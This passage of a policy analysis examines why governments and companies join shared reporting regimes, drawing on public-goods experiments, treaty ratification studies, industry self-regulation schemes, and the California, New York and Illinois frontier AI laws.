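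This suggests that developers are more likely to sign a reporting pledge if they help write its duties, and that the most reluctant signatory will then have a large say in what the reports contain. A law avoids the need to attract members. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2014), in *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, concluded that voluntary coalitions did less for cooperation than compulsory participation. Majority voting inside a voluntary coalition is no substitute for compulsion. In *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012), moving from unanimity to a qualified or simple majority among the members did not significantly change the group's welfare, although it did change the depth and breadth of cooperation.

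### Participation thresholds

McEvoy, in *Not It*, tested thresholds in groups of ten. Players had 60 seconds to join an agreement or opt out, and could see a running count of the others' decisions. If too few joined, the agreement lapsed and nobody paid anything. Each member's contribution gave every player 3 points. It cost the member 7 points in the version with a threshold of three members, and about 15 in the version with a threshold of six. Each threshold was the smallest number of members at which members would gain.

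Agreements took effect in 96% of 52 rounds with the threshold of three, but in only 62% with the threshold of six. Those that took effect averaged 4.3 members with the lower threshold and 6.2 with the higher one. These differences nearly cancelled out, so when failures are counted as zero, the average number of contributors was 4.1 with the lower threshold and 3.8 with the higher one.

McEvoy raised the cost and the threshold together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The members' own gain does not explain the failures, because with exactly enough members, each gained 2 points from the low-cost agreement and nearly 3 from the high-cost one. Outsiders gained 9 and 18 points, respectively. Players could see how many others had joined, so confusion is a less likely cause than players wanting more members or resenting the outsiders' larger gain.

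In theory, players should rush to opt out, leaving slower players to choose between joining and getting nothing. Most early movers joined when the cost was low, but when it was high, at least half of the players in each of the first four positions opted out. A government that announces early that it will not join a demanding treaty might be using the same tactic.

These thresholds are more credible than the eight-of-ten threshold considered earlier, because a group just below McEvoy's threshold would lose by going ahead and the players could not change the rule if the threshold was not met. The experiment therefore does not show whether a threshold works when members would rather lower it than abandon the agreement.

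It also assumes that members comply. In 2008, McEvoy and several co-authors published an experiment in which members could cheat and pay for an outside enforcer. According to Dannenberg and colleagues, member-funded enforcement reduced the average contribution, contrary to the theory. That is discouraging for a reporting regime whose members would have to fund their own inspectors.

### Choosing between an ambitious agreement and a stable one

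Adopters may also be able to choose what kind of problem they face. In *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2015) let groups of five students vote on which of two games to play. Each group voted four times and played the winning game for five rounds after each vote.

One game was a prisoners' dilemma. Everyone started with 5 points and could contribute by giving them up, which gave every player 2 points. If everyone contributed, each player ended with 10 points, while a lone free-rider ended with 13. The other was a tipping game, in which only contributors benefited from others' contributions, so contributing left a player better off if enough others did it too. Full cooperation in the tipping game left each player with 10 points in one treatment and 8 in the other, where contributing required 2 more points.

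When the tipping game and the prisoners' dilemma could both pay 10, eleven of the 20 groups chose the tipping game at the first vote. The other nine switched to it at the second, and no group went back. When the tipping game could pay only 8, all 20 groups began with the prisoners' dilemma and ten never left it. The share of players contributing in the prisoners' dilemma fell from 62% in the first round to 5% in the last. Every group that played the tipping game reached full contribution.

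Players who voted against the tipping game and lost earned more than those who voted against it and won, though the groups that switched might have been more cooperative to begin with. The groups that stayed with the prisoners' dilemma were often those that had cooperated most successfully early on, which made them less willing to switch. The published article, *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (2017), likewise reports that many groups persisted with the prisoners' dilemma and did worse as a result.

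Governments could make the same mistake by insisting on extensive reports that few of them would keep requiring, when members would stay with a shorter common form. The comparison is loose because outsiders got nothing in this tipping game, whereas a government outside a reporting regime can still read whatever developers in the regime publish.

Restricting trade with outsiders is one way to make them worse off. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019), the same two researchers tied cooperation on a public good to cooperation on trade. Whether this helped or hurt depended on how much the players could gain from trade relative to the public good. Threatening market access can therefore backfire, because it also puts the trade at risk.

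### Leading by example

A party that moves first gives something up immediately in the hope that others will follow. In the four-player game with a return of 0.4, a leader loses 0.6 on each point it contributes, after the return. It recovers this only if the other three respond by contributing at least 1.5 extra points between them. In the ten-party example, a party that adopts alone loses 3.5, and it gains overall only if its adoption leads at least four others to adopt.

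In *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (2007), Levati, Güth, Sutter and van der Heijden studied groups in which one member, the leader, contributed first and the others saw the amount before choosing their own. These groups contributed more than groups in which everyone chose at once. Contributions did not differ significantly between groups with one permanent leader and groups whose members took turns leading.

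Followers gave more when the leader gave more, but systematically less than the leader did. Suppose that in the four-player game the leader gives all 20 points and each follower gives 12. The pot then pays everyone 22.4 points. The leader ends with 22.4, slightly more than the 20 they would have had if nobody had contributed, while each follower ends with 30.4. Several later studies found that leaders raise contributions, but experiments published in 2018 by Gächter and Renner and by Gürerk and colleagues found weak or statistically insignificant effects.

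In experiments, leaders achieved more when they could exclude others from the group. The EU could similarly exclude developers from its market. The nearest equivalent for governments would be refusing to share confidential incident reports with those that don't collect their own, but the reports would then protect fewer people.

Levati and her co-authors found that groups with leaders did much better, but only a minority of groups managed to install a leader when they had to do it themselves. This fits the argument that leadership is a public good. A government that legislates first, as the EU did, does not need the others to appoint it as leader.

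### Language models as players

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar game with language models in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. In each of 15 rounds, seven AI agents chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. OpenAI's o1-mini chose the group with sanctions 28% of the time, and o3-mini, at a medium reasoning setting, chose it every time. In the earlier experiment that this one adapted, people were choosing it 93% of the time by the end.

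These results vary too much between models, all of them from 2024 or early 2025, to show what a government or company would do. Agents outside the sanctioning group also received nothing from its pot, so they could not free-ride on its members. Two other experiments deal more directly with AI but less directly with adoption, because players chose between safe and fast development and had no agreement to join. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) used human players, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) used language models.

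### From students to governments and developers

Kosfeld's players earned about €24 each for two hours, and Dannenberg's about €12. A player who refused a three-member body gave up only 3.3 points a round, and people might be less willing to pay for fairness when the stakes are larger. But an official who turns down a reporting agreement gives up no personal income, and may win votes by complaining that foreign companies face lighter requirements. A company's board answers to shareholders and has less freedom to reject a profitable deal out of resentment. If the free-rider is a competitor that could take the company's customers, though, refusing may be the profitable choice.

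The groups were reasonably close in size to the set of parties involved in frontier AI, and in most of the experiments the same people played together repeatedly. But unlike governments and AI developers, every player in a group had the same endowment and the same costs, so none of these experiments tests Olson's prediction that the party with the most at stake will act first. This equality also made it obvious what a fair contribution was. It is harder to say how much Illinois should contribute compared with the EU, and a government may not care if a country with no frontier developers stays out.

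Governments sometimes object when a party is missing from an agreement. Kosfeld and colleagues quote Australia's environment minister, who said in 2001 that he did not think the Kyoto Protocol could succeed without the United States. The protocol took effect anyway, so a large free-rider does not always prevent an agreement.

In the lower-return game, Kosfeld's groups accepted more of the proposed four-member bodies with practice, from about half in the first ten rounds to 86% in the last ten. Governments may not get that practice, because a legislature that rejects a reporting bill could leave the subject for years. The players also knew exactly what the public good was worth to them, and the members of a body contributed automatically. Governments have to guess the value of one another's incident reports and check that developers have filed them honestly.

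The differences between rules are therefore more likely to hold outside the laboratory than the percentages are. If governments behave like Kosfeld's players rather than as Barrett's model assumes, those that hold back can be expected to name particular outsiders as the reason, and to adopt the regime once those outsiders do.

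## Records of earlier shared regimes: treaties, state laws and industry schemes

In practice, governments and companies join shared regimes one at a time, and when they join is evidence about their motives. Economists call these decisions strategic substitutes if each new member makes those still outside slower to join, as theories of free-riding predict, and strategic complements if each new member makes them quicker to join.

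### Why countries hurried to join the Montreal Protocol

Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, applied this test to the ozone treaty. In his model, governments decide in every period whether to join, and membership becomes more worthwhile over time. He estimated how strongly countries must have influenced one another to produce the actual ratification dates, and found that ratifications were complements, meaning that each one made ratifying more worthwhile for other countries. Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa (2022), in *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of research on environmental treaties, report that this influence shortened the time to ratification by an average of 12%, or 208 days, which implies that the average wait would otherwise have been close to five years.

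Economic dependence on other members had the strongest effect, ahead of reputation and fairness. Trade ties alone account for an 11% reduction in the time to ratify. The protocol banned members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, so each time a country joined, those still outside lost another trading partner.

Studies of other treaties support this reading. Neumayer's study of six treaties and 175 countries, included in a survey by Bellelli and colleagues, found that a country's volume of trade mattered only for the three treaties that restrict trade. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman found that countries ratified later amendments to the Montreal Protocol faster when they had signed trade deals that included commitments to the Protocol.

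The main weakness of Wagner's estimate is that it infers influence from the dates when governments joined. New evidence about the ozone hole, or the fund for poorer countries that members agreed in 1990, could have led many governments to join at about the same time without any of them influencing another. How well the model separates these explanations depends on its assumptions. The estimate also covers only one treaty, which was unusually popular. Werth, Russo and Sanches extended the approach to global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020 in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements* (2024), using a model in which countries can leave as well as join.

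A government that declines to adopt AI reporting rules faces no comparable trade ban, so there is little reason to expect the same acceleration.

### Demanding treaties and difficult legislatures

Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification*, studied 220 treaties and 162 countries between 1950 and 2000. For each year, they paired each country with each treaty it had not yet ratified, which gave 538,036 observations. They called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring or enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes.

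A hard treaty had about 24% lower odds of ratification in a given year than a soft one. Countries whose constitutions require a legislative supermajority had about 32% lower odds than countries where the government can ratify alone. Requiring a simple majority made no significant difference. These results partly support Tsebelis's argument about veto players. An extra vote may be no obstacle where the government already controls the legislature, but a supermajority usually requires opposition votes. The predicted chance of ratification was more than twice as high for a soft treaty requiring a simple majority as for a hard treaty requiring a supermajority.

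The study also includes a nearly direct test of free-riding. Treaties about global public goods, such as the climate, had about 42% lower odds of ratification than treaties about domestic ones, such as local wildlife. This gap suggests that free-riding slows ratification, though global treaties may also simply cost more. But countries also seem to follow one another, since each additional country that ratified a treaty raised the odds for the rest by about 2%.

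The study codes treaties crudely. It counts the desertification convention as hard and the whaling convention as soft because it measures whether a treaty has certain provisions, not how much the treaty makes countries change. It also applies information on constitutions from 2007 to the whole half-century. In addition, negotiators do not choose terms at random. If they soften treaties that governments already dislike, the true deterrent effect of hard terms is larger than 24%.

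Researchers also disagree about which treaty terms deter countries from joining. Bernauer, Böhmelt and Koubi examined the effects of different features across about 200 treaties and found that tighter obligations reduced participation but stricter monitoring and enforcement did not. In Leinaweaver's study of 55 agreements, those with precise targets had more ratifications, as did those that required a certain level of participation before taking effect. Bellelli and colleagues read the result on thresholds as support for the theory, but it may instead mean that negotiators attach thresholds to treaties they expect many countries to join. If stricter monitoring does not reduce participation, a reporting treaty could include inspections without losing members.

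Kyoto's record looks more like ordinary free-riding than Montreal's does. Across 164 countries from 1998 to 2009, one country's ratification made others less inclined to ratify, except among particular partners, such as countries linked by investment in green projects. The EU supported a third treaty, the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms, and the United States opposed it. Schneider and Urpelainen found that the more a country depended on one of the two, economically or diplomatically, the more closely its decision followed that power's position. A reporting regime that the EU promoted and the United States resisted could split governments the same way, and the holdouts would then be US allies rather than free-riders.

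### How laws spread between American states

States usually copy one another's laws without an agreement to do so, which leaves room for individuals to spread an idea from state to state. Mintrom (1997), in *Policy Entrepreneurs and the Diffusion of Innovation*, studied school choice, which lets parents pick among schools. He surveyed people prominent in education policy in the 48 contiguous states and identified advocates he regarded as policy entrepreneurs in 26 of those states. He then modelled the chance that each legislature would consider and approve school choice between 1987 and 1992.

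Controlling for rival explanations, he found that entrepreneurs significantly raised both chances. In a follow-up, *Policy Networks And Innovation Diffusion*, Mintrom and Vergari (1998) found that entrepreneurs who were more involved in policy networks were more likely to achieve their goals.

These results favour the theory of entrepreneurial leadership, and the 22 states with no identified entrepreneur provide a comparison that most histories of successful agreements lack. But advocates have good reason to work where the legislature is already receptive. Survey respondents also more easily remember an advocate whose bill passed than one whose bill failed. Both problems would make entrepreneurs look more effective than they were.

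The school choice evidence covers a single policy over six years. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, traced 602 policies from the 1950s to the 2010s. For every state that had not yet adopted a policy, they measured whether similar states had adopted it more often than chance would predict. They judged similarity by distance, by population and economy, by presidential voting, or by which party controlled the state.

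Until the 1990s, proximity was the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a law that others had adopted. Its coefficient was 0.42 in the 2010s, little changed from 0.36 in the 1970s, while the coefficient for similar voting had risen from 0.10 to 0.48. By then the strongest predictor was party control, at 0.64, for states where one party held the governorship and both chambers. A state with a 5% chance of adopting a law in a given year would have about a 7% chance if an unusual number of its neighbours had adopted it, and about a 9% chance if an unusual number of states under the same party had.

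DellaVigna and Kim used these estimates to simulate the spread of a policy that starts in California. Under the patterns of the 1990s, the policy spreads through the West and to states such as Florida. Under those of the 2010s, it spreads to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while nearby Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it. Laws also spread faster than they used to. More of them reach 11 to 20 states within ten years, though reaching more than 20 is no more common than before.

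If a dozen states quickly adopted a reporting law and no others followed, the result would therefore fit both this pattern and the stable partial group in Barrett's model. Checking which party controls the remaining states would help distinguish the two explanations, since states under either party should be tempted to free-ride.

Federal funding does not always overcome party loyalty. When the Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, the federal government paid all the costs of newly eligible people until 2016 and 90% after that. Republican states had more people who stood to benefit, yet many of them refused or delayed. Half a century earlier, 37 states had joined the original Medicaid programme within two years on less generous terms, and their politics did not predict when they joined. Under Olson's theory, a large selective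 incentive should have worked in both cases.

The study describes patterns but does not establish their causes. Two states may adopt the same law because one learned from the other, or because the same lobbyist visited both. A strict law and a weak copy of it also count equally as adoptions in the data.

### Breach notification: fifty laws but no common form

Laws on data breaches are the nearest precedent for AI incident reporting, and they had support from both parties. California passed the first in 2002, requiring organisations to tell Californians when an intruder had obtained certain unencrypted personal data. In early 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint, which had sold records to criminals posing as legitimate customers, at first notified only about 35,000 people in California, then wrote to people in other states after an outcry. About twenty states passed breach laws that year, and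 every state had one by 2018, when Alabama and South Dakota passed theirs.

Free-riding on California's law was a poor option for other states. The law entitled only Californians to a letter, so a state that relied on it left its own residents uninformed. Adopting its own law gave a state a benefit it could keep for itself, as defence spending did for Portugal. AI incident reports are only partly like this, because a report that leads a developer to fix a dangerous model makes people everywhere safer.

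Every state has adopted a data breach notification law, but the laws still differ. Florida gives organisations 30 days to notify people and Texas gives 60, while some states require only that they avoid unreasonable delay. Florida, unlike California, excuses notification if an investigation finds that harm is unlikely. Organisations must also tell the state's attorney general about breaches that affect at least 250 residents in Texas, about 500 in California or Florida, or 1,000 in Alabama.

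These differences between state laws remained after sixteen years of adoption, and Congress did not pass a general law to replace them. This is probably because companies, rather than the legislatures that choose the wording, pay for the differences. If AI incident reporting develops in the same way, the number of states with a law will be a poor measure of whether there is a common regime.

The history is hard to interpret beyond that, because California's example and the ChoicePoint scandal came together. The scandal became public partly because of California's law, and without the scandal there might have been no rush to copy the law.

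### Members who would have acted anyway

Counts of ratifications and state laws show who joined a regime but don't measure what joining changed. Suppose that five AI companies already publishing 19 test results each sign a pledge to publish such results, and five companies publishing four each do not. A year later, the signatories publish 20 each and the others five. Both groups have increased by one, so the pledge has added nothing, although comparing only the later figures would suggest that it added 15 results per company.

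Parties often join a regime because it asks for what they already do or were about to do. Comparing members with outsiders therefore attributes earlier differences to the regime, which is known as the selection problem. Comparing how much each group changed after the regime began is better than comparing their levels, but it is still misleading if the members were already improving faster.

Environmental treaties show how hard it is to judge a shared regime by the number of members. Bellelli and colleagues note that countries rarely break these treaties or punish one another, and that more countries join than the theory predicts. Either free-riding is weaker than economists thought or the treaties require little that members would not have done alone. Studies disagree about the second possibility. One found that members cut pollution more than they would have without a treaty, and another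 found no such effect. Industrial lobbying has no significant effect on ratification in these studies. One explanation is that companies prefer to fight over how governments carry a treaty out, which membership counts would also miss.

### Responsible Care

Responsible Care, a programme run by the American chemical industry's trade association, is a much better test. The association launched it after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. According to Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, the programme began in 1989 as a response to the public's poor opinion of the industry. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and relations with local communities. By the late 1990s the association's members made about 90% of the industry's basic chemicals, so the programme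 would look like a great success if judged by adoption alone.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with non-members over time, adjusting for each plant's size and line of business. It used data on the toxic releases that factories must report to a federal inventory. Members improved no faster than non-members, and by some measures more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism can overcome even a powerful industry body, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

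Selection here was the opposite of that in the pledge example. Companies that polluted more than others in the same business were more likely to take part, presumably because they had the most to gain from a better image. Lenox lists this adverse selection alongside free-riding among the main obstacles to such schemes. In its early years, the programme had no outside inspectors and did not expel members that fell short, so a company could benefit from the shared reputation while leaving the expense to others. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had already identified collective-action problems as a weakness of the scheme.

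Toxic releases are only part of what the programme covered, so the comparison would not show a fall in accidents. It would also understate the benefit if non-members copied members' methods. But comparing members with non-members does avoid crediting Responsible Care with a fall in pollution that happened across the industry. Lenox said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the whole industry was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

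By 2002 the association had responded by replacing the old codes with a new management system and adding a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the more successful schemes have outside pressure, from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and impartial checks on whether members comply.

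### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that ran a nuclear power plant joined. Teams that include staff from rival plants visit each site about every two years and grade it. The institute keeps the grades from the public but reveals them at a meeting of the companies' heads, who can see which companies performed poorly.

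Insurance added a financial reason to take part. The operators own a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures their plants. It requires members to belong to the institute and considers the institute's grades when it sets premiums. Because the operators insure one another, a badly run plant directly costs the others money.

Both industries had suffered a disaster and both feared regulation. But the nuclear operators could find out who was cutting corners and penalize them. They also had more at stake in one another's conduct, because a second meltdown anywhere in the country might have closed every plant. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. And most operators were regional monopolies at the time, so they could help another company run its reactor better without losing customers.

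Even there, peer pressure had a limit. The institute had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after operators were found asleep on duty. The institute then told the company's directors bluntly that the company's management was to blame, and the top executives soon left.

The statistical evidence for the institute is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell sharply in the 1980s, but every operator was a member, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The commission was also tightening its own rules throughout that period, and operators might have improved out of fear. The institute is evidence that competing companies can achieve nearly universal participation and serious inspection of their plants, but it is only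 suggestive evidence of how much this improved safety.

### What frontier AI has in common with these cases

The table sets out conditions that seem to have helped in the earlier regimes.

| Condition | Where it helped | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staying out has a cost | Montreal's trade ban, nuclear insurance | Present for developers that sell in the EU, largely absent for governments |
| Adopters keep some of the benefit | Breach notification | Partly present, since some reports are confidential |
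| Members can detect cheating | Nuclear inspections | Mostly absent, especially for compute figures |
| One member's failure hurts the rest | Nuclear power after 1979 | Plausible, but no accident has yet had that effect |
| Members are few and know one another | Nuclear operators | Present for developers |
| Members compete little | Regional electricity monopolies | Absent |
| A regulator can step in | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Present in some jurisdictions |
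| Poorer members get help | Montreal's fund | Mostly absent |

Public distrust may also help a scheme get adopted. Nash found that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public regards as unsafe or unable to control themselves. Frontier AI increasingly fits that description, but so did the chemical industry, where distrust led to a code with little enforcement.

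In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes supplying the missing penalty through an insurer modelled on the nuclear industry's. A specialised company, ideally a mutual, would insure the few leading AI developers against catastrophic accidents. It could make cover conditional on safety practices, monitor its policyholders and charge careless ones more. Trout thinks developers have a common interest in preventing "an AI Three Mile Island" because it would damage the reputation they share. He does not expect such an insurer to appear unless governments require developers to buy cover. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a commercial stake in the question.

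Trout cites critics who found that insurers have underpriced risks to win market share and encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. A mutual insurer covering rival developers would also have to persuade them to show its inspectors their unreleased models. The nuclear precedent supports private inspection more than public reporting. Nuclear operators accepted frank grades from their peers partly because the institute kept those grades secret. An AI scheme with the same secrecy might make developers more careful but leave governments and the public knowing no more than before.

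## Observed adoption: frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois each enacted a frontier AI reporting law between September 2025 and July 2026. Long passages of the three laws match almost word for word, although the states made no pact to enact them and none of the laws requires other states to join before it takes effect.

### California's two attempts

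California's legislature began with a stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, describes the bill as going much further than the EU's AI Act. It required a "kill switch" for shutting models down completely, and it placed duties on auditors and computing-cluster operators as well as on developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

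That reason is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. After the veto, he convened the expert group that wrote the California report, and Wiener's SB 53 adopted some of its recommendations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and reserved its heavier duties for companies with large revenues, so it does not cover small, specialised models, just as SB 1047 would not have covered them. One draft would have required the attorney general to alert the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous, but the final text left this out.

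The law demands less than was first proposed. It does not include the kill switch or the duties on computing clusters. A draft of SB 53 required annual outside audits from 2030, a start date the Assembly committee said would give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but legislators removed the requirement. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

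This is roughly what Tsebelis's account of veto players predicts. Governor Newsom alone blocked a bill that both chambers had passed, and the eventual law was closer to his position. The veto also left California, where most leading American developers are based, without a reporting law for another year. It doesn't look like free-riding, because Newsom didn't cite leaving regulation to other states as a reason.

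### How New York came to copy California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. California's law therefore cannot have prompted New York's legislators to act, though it determined most of what their law finally required.

The June version was a different kind of law, one that would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, July 2025). It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also covered cheaper models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model at a cost of at least $5 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). CSIS thinks legislators added this rule because of DeepSeek-R1, a powerful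 and apparently cheap Chinese model released in January 2025.

New York's governor has a good deal of control over such a bill. By long-standing agreement, legislators do not send her a bill until she asks for it, and she can leave a controversial one until the end of the year. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* gives the example of a ban on non-compete clauses, which passed in June 2023 and which the governor requested and vetoed on 22 December. She can also sign a bill if legislators agree to pass changes to it, called chapter amendments, in the next session.

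Governor Kathy Hochul used this power to rewrite the whole act. She proposed replacing its text with SB 53's, according to Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) also described the replacement as nearly verbatim. Legislators then negotiated a few changes that made the California text stricter (City & State New York, 2025). Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, but complained in her approval message that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025). Legislators introduced the agreed amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

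To see how much this procedure can matter, suppose that legislators want a law with a strictness of 8, the governor wants 4, and 0 means no law. If she can only sign or veto, legislators can send her a bill at 7.9, which she slightly prefers to no law. If she can make a counter-offer at the end of the year, she can offer 4, and legislators will accept because they prefer it to 0. Preferences are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on who makes the last offer. In practice the legislators could bargain too, which is why New York's law is not identical to California's.

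The match between California's and New York's laws therefore depended on a single decision by Governor Hochul. If she had signed the June text unchanged, the two laws would have covered different sets of companies.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois legislators sent Senate Bill 315 to Governor JB Pritzker on 26 June 2026, and he signed it on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Capitol News Illinois described the law as part of a state-led push for a national framework. Pritzker said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

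The text borrows from both earlier laws. Its safety framework provisions use California's wording, in which a developer describes how it "approaches" each topic, whereas New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. The 72-hour incident deadline, the higher fines for repeat violations and the fees that developers pay match New York's.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mainly adds a yearly audit of whether a large developer has complied with the law's framework and release-report duties. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

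### The three laws compared

The table draws on the Illinois act, the bill amending the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the text of SB 53 in AGORA.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | More than $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
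| Safety framework | Ten topics, reviewed yearly | Same topics, "in detail" | Same topics as California |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | None required | None required | Yearly |
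| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

Published summaries of these laws contain several mistakes. CSIS says Illinois has the same 15-day incident reporting deadline as California, but the enacted text sets 72 hours. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists audits among New York's requirements, but the amended act only requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents an anonymous internal channel for employees, with monthly updates, as an Illinois improvement on California's law, although California's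 SB 53 already includes both.

The laws are most alike in what developers must publish, and differ more in what developers must send to each state and how soon. California's incident reports go to its emergency services office, New York's to a new office in its financial regulator, and Illinois's to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file ownership statements.

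### What happens if a federal rule arrives

All three laws let a state agency designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an acceptable substitute for corresponding state duties. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated federal standard, the state treats it as complying with those duties. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* notes that a later federal standard could therefore replace key state requirements without any state amending its law.

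In California and New York, the clause covers only incident reporting. To qualify, a federal rule must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and must require incident reports at least roughly equivalent to the state's. New York still requires developers to send the state a copy of every incident report when they send it to federal authorities. California doesn't require this, so it could stop receiving reports if developers switched to federal reporting.

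Illinois's clause can cover the whole act, but its conditions are harder to meet because a federal rule must also require independent audits at least as demanding as the state's. If Congress passed a reporting law without audits, California and New York could accept the incident reports developers filed under it, but developers would still have to meet Illinois's requirements separately.

A federal rule weaker than the state laws would not qualify, so developers would have to comply with both unless Congress displaced the state laws. Federal guidance could become enforceable under state law, even though no federal agency has the power to enforce it. Once a developer has chosen to rely on a designated guidance document, failing to meet its standards violates state law, and a state attorney general could seek a fine.

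Morrison Foerster expects the clauses to make courts less likely to find that a federal law implicitly overrides the state laws. The clauses offer no protection if Congress expressly overrides the state laws.

None of the three state laws accepts a report filed in another state, so a developer must report the same serious incident three times. The laws do not defer to foreign rules either. A different bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have treated a developer as complying with one of the bill's duties if it agreed to be bound by the EU's code of practice or reached an agreement with a federal agency, but the law Illinois enacted recognises only federal rules.

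### Whether states were tempted to free-ride

In these three states, developers pay for most of what the laws require, so the ten-party example, in which each adopter bears the cost itself, describes them poorly. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of running the scheme. The laws apply to models that companies deploy in the state, regardless of where they developed them, so a developer cannot avoid the laws by moving its headquarters.

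The burden on developers may also be small. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that much of SB 53 legally requires practices the major companies already claim to follow. Mandatory disclosure has some support from free-market institutions. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules.

Costs this low give a state little reason to hold back, but it may also gain little by passing its own law. Once California had required developers to publish safety frameworks and release reports, people in New York and Illinois could read them for free. A legislature that cared only about those documents didn't need to pass a law.

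California's law could not give New York and Illinois confidential incident reports sent directly to their own officials, a shorter reporting deadline, or the power to fine companies that fail to file. These are private benefits like those Olson and Zeckhauser found in military alliances. Governors and sponsors also get political credit. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented his law as a blueprint for other states, and Pritzker used his signing to criticise the federal government. Either the private benefits or the political credit could explain why New York and Illinois legislated after the main public benefit was already available.

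A state may also benefit when other states pass similar laws. MultiState (2025) suggested that aligned laws in California and New York might better withstand federal pre-emption challenges. If so, each adoption makes the others more valuable, which is the opposite of free-riding. The effect is probably modest, since Congress has the same legal power to override three matching laws as one. Alignment may help more against a separate constitutional argument. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) was written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. It argues that bills like California's and New York's risk breaching limits on state interference with interstate commerce, because their costs outside the state far outweigh their local benefits. Two states with the same requirements add less to those costs than two with conflicting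 ones.

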